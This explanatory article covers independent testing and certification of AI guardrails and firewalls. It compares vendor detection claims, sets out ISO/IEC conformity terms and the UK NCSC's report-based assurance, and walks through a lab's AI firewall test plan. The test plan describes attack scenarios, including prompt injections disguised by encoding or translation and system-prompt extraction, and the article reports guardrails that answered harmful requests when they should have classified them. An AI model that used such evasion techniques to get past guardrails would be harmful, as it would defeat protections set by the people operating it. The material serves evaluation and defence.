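# Independent assurance programs for AI safety tools, and how third-party review differs from certification

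## AI safety tools and the words for checking them

An AI safety tool is a product or piece of software meant to prevent, detect or measure unsafe behaviour in another AI system. The most familiar kind is the guardrail, a filter outside a language model that inspects users' inputs and the model's outputs and can block either. An outside reviewer can publish test results for such a tool, certify it against a standard, or give an opinion on one of its maker's claims. The names for these services overlap, so a buyer who confuses them may rely on an assurance the reviewer didn't give.

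A bank that wants a guardrail for its customer-service chatbot can find performance figures for several products. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advertises on its product page, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, that its filters help block up to 88% of harmful text and image content and that a separate check identifies correct answers with up to 99% accuracy. Lakera, a competitor, advertises a false positive rate of 0.16% (a false positive is a harmless input or output that the tool wrongly blocks or flags). An undated leaderboard, *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages*, lists the Amazon product as catching 5.7% of prompt injections (hostile instructions planted in the text a model reads) and ranks a GuardionAI product first, with 84.6%.

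All of these numbers could be true at once. Amazon's 88% is for harmful content, the leaderboard's 5.7% is for prompt injection, and "up to" means a best case. Amazon also lets customers set the thresholds of its content filters, and a stricter setting will usually catch more attacks but also block more harmless messages. Lakera's false positive rate means little without the share of attacks caught, since a filter that never blocked anything would have no false positives. The bank cannot tell from these numbers how often the product would fail in its own chatbot.

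Until recently, there were few independent tests of AI safety tools. In March 2026, two testing companies announced programs to test them within days of each other. NSS Labs (2026) stated that nobody had yet validated these products independently through standardized testing, and SecureIQLab's *Up to 20 AI Firewall Vendors Face First Independent Security Validation* (2026) described the makers' claims as based on self-reported tests. Both companies sell testing, so they benefit from making this criticism. Academic researchers had already tested some guardrails, but mostly those whose model files anyone can download.

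### What counts as an AI safety tool

Sellers call roughly the same products guardrails, AI firewalls or runtime protection systems. NSS Labs groups them as "AI Protection Systems", tools that work outside the model, application or agent to monitor traffic and apply rules to it. Many of them contain a content classifier, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe. Meta's LlamaGuard, Google's ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian are examples that anyone can download. The classifier only produces the label, and the software around it determines whether to block the message, warn someone or log the event. Two products with the same classifier can therefore behave quite differently.

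An agent monitor checks an AI agent's actions, such as sending email, querying a database or running code, as well as its text. It is meant to detect when the agent is about to do something it should not, and sometimes to stop it. Test suites are also safety tools, although they block nothing. A test suite is a set of prompts or tasks with rules for scoring the responses. JailbreakBench, for example, pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones. A faulty guardrail lets an attack through or keeps a customer from getting an answer, while a faulty test suite leads people to believe a misleading score.

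Reviewing a tool is separate from reviewing the model it protects. Suppose a tester sends a harmful request to the bank's chatbot, the guardrail misses it, and the model refuses anyway. A test of the whole chatbot would count this as a success, although the guardrail failed. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) observes that earlier evaluations mostly looked at the protected models, and that many benchmarks consist of requests so plainly harmful that a well-trained model would refuse them without a guardrail.

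Young tested ten downloadable guardrail models in isolation, using 1,445 prompts, and found faults that a test of the whole system could easily hide. The LlamaGuard models correctly let through 97 to 99% of harmless prompts but caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of harmful ones. Two other guardrails sometimes answered harmful requests instead of classifying them.

Pakzad (2026), in *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, a post for the software company Mozilla.ai, argues that guardrails get far less scrutiny than the models they govern. For years most were proprietary classifiers that outsiders saw only as unexplained refusals, and Pakzad credits open models with making independent evaluation possible. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, treats evaluating safeguards as separate work from evaluating what a model can do. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers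 to state what their safeguards must achieve and against whom, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessment, and then decide whether the evidence and plan are sufficient. The Institute wrote this for developers of frontier models, but a maker of guardrails could follow the same steps. The first step is to state a requirement, which is also where the formal vocabulary of checking starts.

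### First, second and third parties

That vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write technical standards for most industries. Their standard *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000), published in 2020 and confirmed in 2025, defines the terms. Conformity assessment means demonstrating that a product, process, organization, person or claim fulfils specified requirements. A specified requirement is any stated need or expectation, whether detailed or general.

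The standard classifies checking by who does it. The maker of the bank's guardrail does first-party work when it tests its own product. The bank does second-party work when it tests the guardrail before buying it, because the bank has a user's interest in the result. A third party is independent of the provider and has no such interest.

A reviewer from outside the company is not necessarily a third party. A consultant who acts for the maker and under its control does first-party work, and a firm that audits suppliers under the bank's control does second-party work. ISO/IEC also count regulators and consumer groups as second parties, because they represent users. The classification depends on control, and the standard warns against confusing these labels with the parties to a contract. A laboratory that the maker pays can therefore count as a third party if the maker does not control it.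 Whether the fee biases its judgement is a question of impartiality, which ISO/IEC define separately as objectivity about the outcome.

### Testing, confirming and certifying

ISO/IEC 17000 defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. For example, a laboratory can test the guardrail by sending it 1,000 attack prompts and counting how many get through. The definition does not require a pass mark, though a test report may include the laboratory's opinion on whether the product meets a requirement.

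Verification and validation both rely on objective evidence. Verification confirms that a claim about the past is true, such as "In March the guardrail blocked 950 of these 1,000 prompts", while validation confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible, such as "this guardrail is suitable for an English-language banking chatbot". Testing companies use the words more loosely, and what NSS Labs and SecureIQLab sell as "validation" is mostly testing by these definitions.

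Once the evidence has been collected, it is reviewed for adequacy, and then a decision is made on whether it shows that the requirements are met. Attestation means issuing a statement, based on that decision, that the requirements are met. ISO/IEC call attestation by the maker a declaration and attestation by a third party certification. They have no special term for attestation by a buyer.

Accreditation is also a third-party attestation, but it covers the laboratory or certification body that does the checking. It attests that the body is competent, impartial and consistent in particular activities. It does not attest to the quality of the tools the body checks, so a guardrail with a report from an accredited laboratory may have done badly in every test.

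Each kind of checking body has its own companion standard. Cofrac, the French accreditation body, lists which standard goes with which kind of body in *Testing (excluding medical examinations)*. The last column of the table shows what each body would give the bank.

| Body | Standard for the body | What it issues |
|---|---|---|
| Testing laboratory | ISO/IEC 17025 | A report of the characteristics it determined |
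| Validation or verification body | ISO/IEC 17029 | A statement that confirms, or declines to confirm, a client's claim |
| Product certification body | ISO/IEC 17065 | A certificate that a product fulfils specified requirements |
| Management-system certification body | ISO/IEC 17021-1 | A certificate that an organization runs a system for managing some part of its work |

These standards apply to the organizations that do the checking and don't define a good guardrail. For example, ISO/IEC's *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017) covers the competence, impartiality and consistent operation of laboratories, whatever they test. ISO does not issue certificates, and its *conformity assessment* page directs readers who want one to an outside certification body.

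Management systems cause the most confusion. A management system is an organization's policies and procedures for running an activity. *ISO/IEC 17021-1 Conformity Assessment*, from the American accreditation body ANAB, describes certification of a management system as a means of assurance that the organization has implemented it. The familiar certificates for quality (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001) are of this kind, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015*. So is the newer certificate for managing AI (ISO/IEC 42001). A maker can hold all three even if no certification body has ever tested its guardrail.

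### Where assurance and certification part

In formal sources, certification is a form of assurance, although people in the field often speak of the two as alternatives. ISO describes certification as written assurance from an independent body. *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), published by the British science ministry, DSIT, uses "assurance", a term from accountancy, to mean measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system. It treats certification as one possible way of doing the communicating.

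ISO/IEC's definitions of certifying a product and confirming a claim overlap. Certification is any third-party attestation about an object of assessment other than a checking body, and a claim can be such an object. On that wording, an independent firm that confirms a maker's claim about its guardrail has certified the claim. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2019), the standard for validation and verification bodies, distinguishes the two by time. Certification attests conformity for a defined period, whereas a validation or verification statement reflects the situation only when it is issued. Programs may call these statements "opinions" or "reports", and may set levels of assurance, meaning degrees of confidence in the claim. The standard lists artificial intelligence among the fields that might come to use such statements.

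The everyday distinction between third-party review and certification is real, though it has little to do with the word "assurance". When people call a review a certification, they usually mean that it has a fixed standard, a yes-or-no decision, a mark or certificate that the maker can display, and duties that continue after the decision. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2012), which sets out the rules for product certifiers, shows how these features work together.

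A certificate's scope must identify the product, the certification scheme, and the standard with its publication date. The maker signs an enforceable agreement to keep fulfilling the requirements, give the certifier access for any later checks, and record complaints and act on them. It must also report without delay any change that may affect conformity, including modifications to the product. That could be the most demanding duty for a maker that retrains its guardrail's classifier every few weeks. If the certifier suspends or withdraws the certificate, the maker must stop using advertising that refers to it. The certifier may not design the product or advise the maker on it. ISO/IEC confirmed the 2012 edition of these requirements in 2024 and now list it for revision.

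A review can have some of the four features without the others. Some product certification schemes repeatedly check samples from the factory and the market, while others, ISO/IEC note, consist only of type testing, in which the certifier examines one specimen. An opinion on a claim can also be a plain yes or no. A laboratory that awards a logo to every product scoring above 90% has a pass mark and a badge, whatever it calls its program. A buyer therefore learns more by asking which of the four features a review has than by reading its title.

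Sources disagree about how much weight to put on the first feature, the fixed standard. DSIT is strict, saying that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". ISO/IEC are more permissive and allow a program for confirming claims to rest on a law, a sector scheme or an individual agreement with the client. They also allow the requirement to be as general as the claim being free from material misstatements, meaning errors big enough to matter to the people who rely on the claim.

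### Tested behaviour, conformity and fitness for purpose

The bank wants to know whether the guardrail will work in its chatbot. This is a question of fitness for purpose, meaning suitability for a particular use in a particular setting. A test report instead covers how the product behaved under the tester's conditions, and a certificate covers whether it met the requirements in the standard. Of the activities described above, only validation is defined in terms of a specific intended use.

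A certificate is evidence of fitness for purpose to the extent that the standard's requirements describe that purpose. A standard might require a guardrail to stop 90% of a published list of English prompt injections. A product could meet it and still let a bank's chatbot recommend shares, which the bank would probably want to prevent. AWS gives a banking assistant that avoids investment advice as an example of how customers configure its product. The certificate would be accurate, but the bank would be wrong to take it as evidence that the product blocks investment advice. A standard for banking chatbots, with requirements about investment advice and the languages customers use, would be far more useful to the bank but less useful to a hospital.

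Research on guardrails suggests that they can perform much worse in use than in testing. In Young's study, the most accurate model overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of 145 prompts that Young had written for the study. With so few new prompts, the second figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, which is far too small to explain the drop. Young suspects that the public prompts had leaked into the training data. The new prompts may also have been harder, since many of them disguised harmful requests as research or corporate business. Under either explanation, a buyer who relied on the 91% figure would have overestimated the model's accuracy against attackers who write their own prompts. An IBM model, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, lost only 6.5 points, so buyers cannot correct for the drop by subtracting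 a fixed amount from every model's score.

Test results can depend on the setting even when the prompts stay the same. Many company chatbots look up documents and add them to the conversation before the model answers, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested five guardrails and found that adding a single harmless, irrelevant document reversed some of their verdicts. The experiments used one collection of documents, and other guardrails may hold up better. Still, a bank whose chatbot retrieves account terms should want to know whether the guardrail was tested with retrieved documents in the conversation.

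Some failures occur because a tool lacks the information it needs. Pakzad and a colleague wrote guardrail policies in English and Farsi for a system advising refugees, and found that guardrails working from the text alone often approved answers they could not check, such as a referral to an aid organization that might not exist. The guardrails also scored identical policies differently in the two languages. Adding web search changed a guardrail's evidence more often than its verdict. In a session with 35 participants, the versions with and without search reached the same verdict 90% of the time.

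Simple arithmetic can also show whether a tool with a good score would be useful in practice. The leaderboard gives GuardionAI's guardrail a detection rate of 84.6%, a false positive rate of 16.3% and a precision of 88.1%, precision being the share of its alarms that were real attacks. Together, these figures imply that attacks made up a little under 60% of the test prompts. Attacks would be rarer among messages from a bank's customers. If one message in 1,000 were an attack, the same detection and false positive rates would produce about 163 false alarms for every 1,000 messages and catch less than one attack. Only about one alarm in 190 would be real, so a bank could hardly use the same guardrail.

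None of these documents insures the buyer, either. A statement of conformity is meant to give assurance that a product meets the requirements, but ISO/IEC say this assurance does not by itself provide contractual or other legal guarantees. If the bank wants compensation when the guardrail fails, it has to rely on its contract with the maker or on the law.

People disagree about what an outside reviewer of AI safety tools should provide. Some want reviewers to publish their tests and results without passing or failing the tool, and let buyers judge whether it is fit for their use. Others want certification against a standard, with a decision that buyers can act on and ongoing duties for the maker. A third group wants the maker to state exactly what its tool does and for which use, and an independent reviewer to give an opinion on whether the evidence supports that claim.

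## The case for reporting test results without a pass mark

A pass mark reduces a tester's findings to "pass" or "fail". Opponents argue that buyers need the details because different buyers face different attackers and use the same product in different ways, and because attackers change their methods after the certifier has decided.

Suppose a laboratory tests two guardrails. The first blocks 96% of attacks and wrongly blocks 4% of harmless messages. The second blocks 85% of attacks and wrongly blocks 0.2% of harmless messages. If the pass mark is 90% of attacks, only the first gets a certificate. But if a chatbot receives 100,000 harmless messages a day, the first guardrail would block 4,000 of them and the second only 200. A bank whose chatbot only explains opening hours and fees might well prefer the second, while a bank whose chatbot can move money would probably want the first. Adding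 a pass mark for false positives wouldn't solve this, because whoever set it would have to decide how many harmless messages it is acceptable to block in order to stop one more attack, and the two banks disagree about that.

The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made a similar case for ordinary technology products in 2021. Helen L, who headed its technical assurance group, argued in comments quoted by the news site UKAuthority that checklists suit products whose use is fully known in advance and whose surroundings and attackers rarely change. In cyber security, however, an attack that takes a well-funded team today can soon become an off-the-shelf tool.

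Her colleague Chris Ensor objected to the cost of a single high standard. NCSC's *Principles Based Assurance (PBA)* (2024) makes the same objection, on the grounds that organizations face different kinds of attacker. Critical infrastructure, defence and intelligence bodies are likely to be singled out by skilled attackers with time and money. Many other organizations only need to withstand attackers who use ready-made tools against publicly known flaws. If every product had to resist the first kind of attacker, assessments would take longer, costs would rise sharply and buyers would have few products to choose from.

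### Why NCSC gave up most of its certificates

NCSC had experience with certifying security products through Commercial Product Assurance (CPA), which its forerunner, CESG, launched in 2011, at first for the public sector. CESG published detailed requirements for each category of product, and laboratories checked products against them. CESG's *CPA Update* describes a further check on the maker's engineering practices, meant to give confidence that the product would not get worse while its certificate lasted.

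*Assurance by Principle* (Spencer, 2023), a study for the British research institute RISCS, explains why policymakers lost faith in CPA. CESG had wanted a lighter alternative to Common Criteria, an international certification scheme that had a reputation for being slow and expensive and had certified products that turned out to have vulnerabilities. CPA soon attracted similar complaints that it took time, cost money and encouraged box-ticking. Some makers stayed out, and laboratories left. The makers of Egress Protect, an email encryption product, hired BSI, the British standards company, for its 2020 re-certification because their first laboratory no longer offered CPA evaluations.

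Policymakers also worried that certificates gave buyers a reason to pick a certified product over a better uncertified one, since they would have an excuse if it failed. This concern is also the main argument against publishing full results and awarding a pass as well, because a buyer who can point to a certificate has little need to read the results. Spencer reports the concern but doesn't measure how often buyers behaved this way.

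NCSC's plan to phase out CPA became public in 2020, but smart meters kept their certificates. The energy department confirmed in May 2024 that ownership of the scheme would move to an industry committee, according to SECCo's *Transition of CPA Scheme Ownership to SSC*. SECCo's *CPA Security Characteristics* lists four kinds of device that can be certified: gas meters, electricity meters, communications hubs, and switches that control electrical loads in the home. The committee still issues certificates, including SEC Security Sub-Committee's *CPA Build Standard Certificate* (2025), which covers one maker's development practices until October 2031.

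The exception fits Helen L's argument, because a smart meter has one known use on one network. Someone also has to decide whether it may connect. SECCo's *Security Characteristic modifications CPA Security Characteristics and risk review* explains that only certified equipment can join the central list of devices that energy companies may communicate with. Deciding what joins such a list requires a yes-or-no result, and Spencer accepts that a method without one is hard to use in strict regulation.

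### From a principle down to its evidence

Principles Based Assurance (PBA) is the method NCSC developed to replace CPA. Cyber Resilience Testing (CRT), a service launched in 2025, uses PBA to assess how well products connected to the internet or another public network would withstand attacks through those connections.

The reasoning behind PBA comes from industrial safety. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, Lord Cullen's inquiry criticized regulations that prescribed solutions instead of setting objectives. It also recommended that companies in dangerous industries maintain safety cases, which are reasoned arguments that an operation is safe enough. In the 1990s, Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield, at the consultancy Adelard, developed a method called "claims, arguments, evidence" for laying out such arguments.

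A claim is a true-or-false statement about a product. Evidence, such as a test result, supports or rebuts a claim. An argument connects the two, often by breaking a broad claim into narrower ones that are easier to check. NCSC gives the example of the claim that a product "protects itself from persistent compromise". The argument breaks this into the claims that the product detects and acts on a compromise within two seconds, and that it then stops operating. A test facility could check both by deliberately compromising the device, timing its response and seeing whether it shuts down.

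NCSC has written the claims for CRT in advance. Its *Product Cyber Resilience Testing (CRT) Assurance Principles and Claims* (2025) sets out 18 principles under five themes. Each principle has a list of claims and a tree diagram showing how those claims support it. The first four themes, with 14 of the principles, match the government's code of practice for software makers and mostly concern how a maker develops, updates and supports its software. The fifth covers the particular product's features.

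The fifth theme includes the principle "Enable the logging and monitoring of security events", which NCSC breaks into the five claims below. NCSC suggests documents, interviews, and audits of test plans and results as evidence but doesn't require any particular kind, so the right-hand column gives examples that might suit the bank's guardrail.

| NCSC's claim, in brief | Possible evidence for a guardrail |
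|---|---|
| The maker has defined all security events | A written list that includes failed logins and changes to the blocking rules |
| The product logs each event when it occurs | A demonstration in which someone changes a rule and the assessor finds the entry |
| The log data has a defined format | The specification, compared with a sample of real entries |
| The product protects the integrity of the logs | Results of a test in which someone tried to alter an entry |
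| Only authorized users can open the logs | An attempt to open them from an ordinary user's account |

The claims depend on each other. A product can't reliably log an event that nobody defined, and a log is of little use if an intruder can edit it. The tree shows this reasoning. Spencer found that older schemes instead tied evidence to low-level requirements, and often left it unclear how meeting them made a product secure.

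A tree can still have gaps, and here none of the five claims covers whether anyone looks at the logs. Spencer gives a fictional finding, in the style of an older NCSC scheme for custom evaluations, about a system whose operators read the logs only after something had gone wrong. He warns more generally that meeting every item listed under a principle is not by itself a strong argument that the product meets the principle. A later version of the method, by Bloomfield and John Rushby, therefore has assessors look for "defeaters", conditions that would undermine the argument.

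If the evidence for a claim falls short, the assessor follows the tree upward and states what this means for the principle, usually as a risk. For example, if the guardrail's maker can't show that its logs resist tampering, the report might warn that an intruder could switch off a blocking rule and erase the record. *Making Principles Based Assurance a reality*, which Duncan A wrote for the NCSC in 2022, explains that buyers have to manage such risks themselves. The bank could, for instance, copy the logs to a separate server as the guardrail writes them.

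### What the maker may change and what the facility reports

A maker can assess its own product against the claims or hire an NCSC-approved facility to do it. NCC Group (2025), which runs one of these facilities, reported that there were three at launch. There were four by the time Infinum published *We Became One of Only Four NCSC-Certified Cyber Resilience Test Facilities*. NCSC's *One small step for Cyber Resilience Test Facilities* announced the first completed reports in January 2026.

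GRC Solutions, which carried out the first evaluation, began by checking whether NCSC's claims accurately described the product and changing those that did not. The maker may also propose different claims, as long as they don't weaken the principle. For example, a guardrail that relies entirely on a customer's existing login system has no passwords of its own, so a claim about how it stores them would make little sense. This flexibility lets the assessment cover new designs that a fixed standard might exclude.

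It also makes products harder to compare, because the reports on two guardrails may be based on different claims. Spencer expects that what counts as an equivalent evaluation "may remain fuzzy", and that some evaluators will be more cautious than others. Evaluators also have limited budgets and must choose what to examine. In a pilot, one maker was unsure whether the evaluation covered the operating system its product ran on. Spencer recommends that NCSC try different ways of setting the scope, and says each report should state how its scope was chosen.

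After GRC Solutions and the maker agreed on the claims, they gathered evidence from documents, samples of records, interviews, workshops and demonstrations. Much of this is closer to auditing than to testing as ISO/IEC define it, despite the service's name. GRC Solutions doesn't list attacks on the product among its methods, although the pilot evaluations Spencer studied included penetration testing, in which the evaluators try to break in.

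The finished report describes the system, lists the key risks and gives a colour-coded summary for each principle. Spencer includes a fictionalized summary, based on pilot reports, for a product that moves files between networks with different levels of secrecy. In it, the evaluators can't get around the product's controls and find that it works as expected. But they can make it unavailable by flooding it with messages, and they note that it doesn't check incoming files for malware. A certificate would have given every buyer the same answer, but the malware finding matters only to buyers that don't already scan their files, who will need to add a scanner.

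### Buyers who want a yes or no

CRT has no minimum level that a product must reach, according to BSI's *Inside the NCSC's Cyber Resilience Testing (CRT)*. NCSC chose this so that buyers would not rely on a certificate that doesn't suit their own risks. In BSI's example, a transport operator may care most about keeping a service running, while a school may care more about keeping data confidential.

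Many buyers would still rather have a yes or a no, but they can use the report to set their own pass mark. The bank could reject any guardrail whose report shows an unmet claim about log integrity, and a hospital could choose a different requirement. Procurement rules could also set a pass mark, although BSI knows of none that require CRT so far. GRC Solutions, which sells the evaluations, has noticed several public bodies starting to ask about them. But to set its own pass mark, a buyer needs staff who know which claims matter, and a small charity may not have them.

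Spencer explains this trade-off using Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, from cybernetics. An organization that faces more varied conditions needs more information and more varied ways of responding to it to keep the same control over what happens. A certificate contains very little information but is easy to act on. A detailed report contains more, but this only helps if someone in the organization can interpret it.

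NCSC wants people who are not security experts to be able to use its reports. That may be difficult, because an evaluator writes for many possible buyers without knowing their circumstances. Under the older custom scheme, NCSC's specialists wrote the summary for a particular customer. Spencer recommends testing the new reports on readers and studying real purchases, including cases where only some of the competing products have a report. He also wants each summary to list where further testing by the buyer would add the most confidence. His study, done before CRT launched, drew on more than 30 expert interviews, four workshops and documents from pilots. It gives good reasons to think that reports could improve buyers' decisions, but it did not measure whether they do.

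Some commentators describe CRT as a certification scheme anyway. The law firm Weightmans' *New UK product assurance initiative to boost cyber resilience* said that test facilities would issue certificates to products. NCSC added to the confusion in 2022, when Duncan A promised a certificate. It would have confirmed that an independently validated assessment had followed proper process, not that the product was good. BSI later said that CRT has no certificates.

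Makers and laboratories also have a reason to make a report sound like a pass. Becrypt announced that its operating system had been "successfully evaluated". NCC Group's *Strengthening cross-domain product assurance to support Acubed IT’s entry into international markets* (2026) explains that the assessment was not pass-or-fail, but under a headline saying the customer "met" NCSC's expectations. Some buyers will probably take both to mean "passed", and the colours in the summary make it easy to count greens instead of reading about risks.

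Reports without a pass mark still go out of date as threats change. Several of Spencer's interviewees complained that this happens quickly with one-off evaluations. Someone has to update the report when a researcher finds a new vulnerability, and Spencer leaves open who that should be. Fewer makers might take part if they had to pay for updates, but buyers might lose confidence if updates were optional. Duncan A hopes that makers will collect evidence as part of their engineering, so that they can produce assurance statements continuously.

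### Whether the product does its job

NCSC's claims document explicitly excludes how well a product performs its intended function, "security or otherwise", and refers that question to other assurance services. A firewall could therefore have an excellent CRT report and still let through most of the traffic it should stop. For the bank's guardrail, the report would cover things like how the maker tests its updates and who can read the logs, but not how many prompt injections the guardrail catches.

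This is a limit of CRT, not of reporting without a pass mark. Spencer studied pilot reports that did state whether the product functioned as expected, and he recommends making this the overall goal of every PBA evaluation. One interviewee wanted to know whether a product "does what it says on the tin". NCSC has also written principles about function for some products. Under one of them, a product for moving data between networks should protect against unauthorized export of information, which is much of the reason for buying it.

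NCSC does not appear to have published a claims document for AI products. It has published *Machine learning principles*, but these are meant to inform decisions rather than serve as a comprehensive assurance framework or checklist, according to UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for security in machine learning*. A guardrail could go through CRT today, as any connected product can, but the standard claims would cover it only as ordinary software.

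A claims document for guardrails might start with the principle that a guardrail should protect a model against instructions hidden in the documents it retrieves. Spencer points out that "protect" only has meaning relative to a level of threat, so the next step would be to specify the attackers and the kinds of document. Programs such as SecureIQLab's, which test AI firewalls themselves, could supply evidence for the lowest-level claims.

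However, those claims would need numbers. A claim in this method has to be true or false, but a guardrail catches some attacks and misses others, so the claim would have to be something like "the guardrail catches at least 90% of these attacks". That brings back a small pass mark at the bottom of the tree. The report could limit the pass mark's influence by giving the measured rate next to the claim, so that a bank that needs 95%, or would accept 80%, could decide for itself.

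## One testing program for AI firewalls, from scope to report

A lab that tests AI firewalls has to decide which products and attacks to include, how to configure the products, and how to turn thousands of blocked and missed messages into a score. SecureIQLab, one of the two companies that announced testing programs in March 2026, published most of these decisions in advance in its *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026). The plan mainly aims to provide "independent, evidence-based assurance" that a product can reduce real-world risk and still be practical to run. The lab wants security chiefs at organizations like the bank to use the results when they choose products.

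### Which products and which attacks

The program covers products that sit between an application and a language model and can act on a message before it arrives. SecureIQLab accepts firewalls built only for language models, broader AI security products, and web-security platforms that have added protection for language models. It looked for market leaders, products that analysts or security professionals had mentioned, and new entrants with a different approach. In March it was considering 18 products, including Google's Model Armor, Cloudflare's Firewall for AI and Lakera, which it lists under the security company Check Point. The list does not include Amazon's guardrails.

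The lab excludes systems for training models, web firewalls with no features for language models, and tools that check how an AI system is set up but don't intervene while it runs. These exclusions are easy to justify because the products don't claim to do what the test measures.

The exclusion of standalone firewalls for AI agents will matter more to some buyers. SecureIQLab includes control over what agents do in its definition of AI security, and one of its scenarios tests whether a product stops unsafe use of plugins, the add-ons through which a model can act. But the lab limits that scenario to the controls a general AI firewall has, and it also excludes the systems that coordinate agents. A bank whose chatbot can move money would find only one scenario that directly addresses plugin misuse.

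The plan has 32 scenarios, of which 24 are attacks. Eight of the attacks concern the model's input, including prompt injections (some disguised by encoding or translation), card numbers that customers type in, and floods of requests that run up costs. Another 13 concern its output, such as confidential data, harmful content, malicious code, invented citations, and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). The last three concern the documents a chatbot retrieves, including one attack in which someone has planted false information to influence a business decision.

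SecureIQLab took its categories from the OWASP Top 10, a list of the ten main security risks for language-model applications published by the nonprofit OWASP. The list includes compromised supply chains, but no scenario has the stated objective of detecting one. That is reasonable, because a filter that checks messages has little chance of detecting that somebody tampered with the model before the customer installed it. Still, "tested against the OWASP Top 10" would slightly overstate the program's coverage.

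The plan gives each scenario a short objective and directs readers to the lab for details. It doesn't state how many prompts each scenario contains, so readers can't tell whether a result will be based on ten prompts or ten thousand.

A few of the objectives also don't separate the firewall's effect from that of the system it protects. One is to check whether the application safely encodes web code written by the model, and another is to check whether the model's database queries are made safe before they run. Well-written software around the model could pass both tests even if the firewall did nothing. Young avoided this problem by testing guardrails in isolation. The lab could separate the two effects by running the same attacks with the firewall switched off, but the plan doesn't mention this.

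The remaining eight scenarios test for false positives, using legitimate requests that resemble attacks. The lab doesn't pair them with particular attacks, but most have an obvious counterpart, as the table shows.

| Attack the product should stop | Harmless request it should let through |
|---|---|
| A direct prompt injection | Security training material that discusses prompt injection |
| An injection hidden in outside content | Malicious text quoted so that the model can analyse it |
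| An injection disguised by translation or encoding | An ordinary prompt in several languages or scripts |
| An attempt to extract passwords or other secrets | Ticket, order and invoice numbers |
| Payment card data in a prompt | A 16-digit number that isn't a card number |
| Model output that contains a malicious command | A request to explain a command without running it |
| Toxic or harmful content | A company policy on harassment or violence |
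| An oversized prompt meant to exhaust resources | A long contract that someone wants summarized |

This is a good way to catch crude filters. A product that blocks every 16-digit number would do well on card data but fail on the harmless numbers. However, these requests are much harder to classify than most of what a bank's customers write, so a product that wrongly blocks 5% of them would probably block a far smaller share of ordinary messages. The results will be more useful for comparing products than for predicting how many customers a product would wrongly block.

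### Setting up and attacking the products

SecureIQLab builds one or more applications around a language model and fills them with documents and invented personal data. It also plants canary values, unique strings that prove a leak if they appear in an answer. Each maker's product gets its own isolated environment.

The lab uses the settings each maker recommends by default. It turns on all the relevant protections that are generally available, adds no rules of its own, and discloses any exceptions. The lab explains that companies commonly deploy security products this way. Default settings also keep makers from tuning their products for the test.

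But if one maker ships strict default settings and another ships lenient ones, the results will partly reflect those defaults, and a customer who changed the thresholds could get a different ranking. The attack tests also probably won't cover the bank's custom rule that its chatbot must avoid investment advice. The lab does rate how precisely customers can write rules for different users, applications and kinds of data. The bank could learn from that rating that it can write its rule, but not whether the product would enforce it.

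Before the main test, the lab runs a smoke test, a short check that the product intercepts messages, stops obvious attacks, writes logs and stays stable. Without this check, a connection problem could be mistaken for a flaw in the product. The makers then had until about 1 May to comment on the configuration, and the main test was due to start on 18 May.

In the main test, the lab uses both automated scripts and human testers, who look for attacks the scripts would miss. It repeats each test case several times. SecureIQLab (2026) announced that AI agents on its testing platform would generate the attacks, adapt them and score the results. Its head of engineering, Ahmed Garhy, argued that a platform with fixed scripts would be out of date before it could publish anything.

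Adaptive attacks are more realistic because real attackers also change their approach when something fails, but adaptation makes products harder to compare. If an agent finds a trick against one firewall and never tries it on the next, the second will score better without being a better product. The agents also learn from each engagement, according to SecureIQLab, so products tested later could face a more skilled attacker. The plan includes preventing "shared learning effects" between the makers' environments, which would address this if it applies to the agents too. Replaying every successful attack against all the products before calculating scores would also help, but the plan doesn't describe such a step.

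### Disputes, retests and withdrawals

Makers that take part see their preliminary results and have two weeks to dispute them, with evidence. If a maker shows that SecureIQLab configured its product wrongly, the lab may retest it. The lab applies any change in scoring to all the products. It makes the final decision on disputes and won't change results after publication.

This stage can correct errors, because a maker knows its product better than the lab does. It also gives makers more influence than buyers have. A maker will look for mistakes that lowered its score and has no reason to report one that raised it, so corrections will tend to raise scores. Limiting retests to proven configuration errors keeps this effect small.

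If the testers find a new vulnerability in a product, they tell the maker privately and allow time for a fix before publishing the vulnerability. Customers are therefore among the last to know, but publishing immediately would help attackers before a fix was ready.

A maker can't withdraw just because its results are bad. SecureIQLab considers requests to opt out on only three grounds: the product is outside the scope of the test, it isn't generally available yet, or publication would not serve the public interest. The lab decides whether a ground applies. The third ground is vague, and makers can ask to opt out until the dispute stage ends, by which time they have seen their scores. If the lab accepts a request before it has finished configuring the products, it lists the maker as "Participant, not tested". If it has already tested the product, it uses the label "Tested, not published".

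These labels help protect against selective publication because readers can see that a result is missing, though not why. "Tested, not published" could describe an unfinished product that the lab should never have included, or one with a flaw so serious that the lab thought it dangerous to publish the results. A buyer who sees that label should ask the maker for the results.

### What AMTSO checks and what it doesn't vouch for

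The rules on notices and disputes come largely from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), a nonprofit that brings together security companies and the labs that test their products. It originally focused on antivirus software, but it also lists tests of firewalls. SecureIQLab designed its plan to comply with version 1.3 of AMTSO's standard and based it on AMTSO's *Test Plan Template and Usage Directions* (2020).

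AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (version 1.2, 2019) mainly governs how testers and makers deal with each other. A tester must notify every maker whose product it might test, by sending or posting at least one notice between two months and five business days before the test starts. A maker can then become a "participant" and work with the tester. If it doesn't, the tester may include its product anyway.

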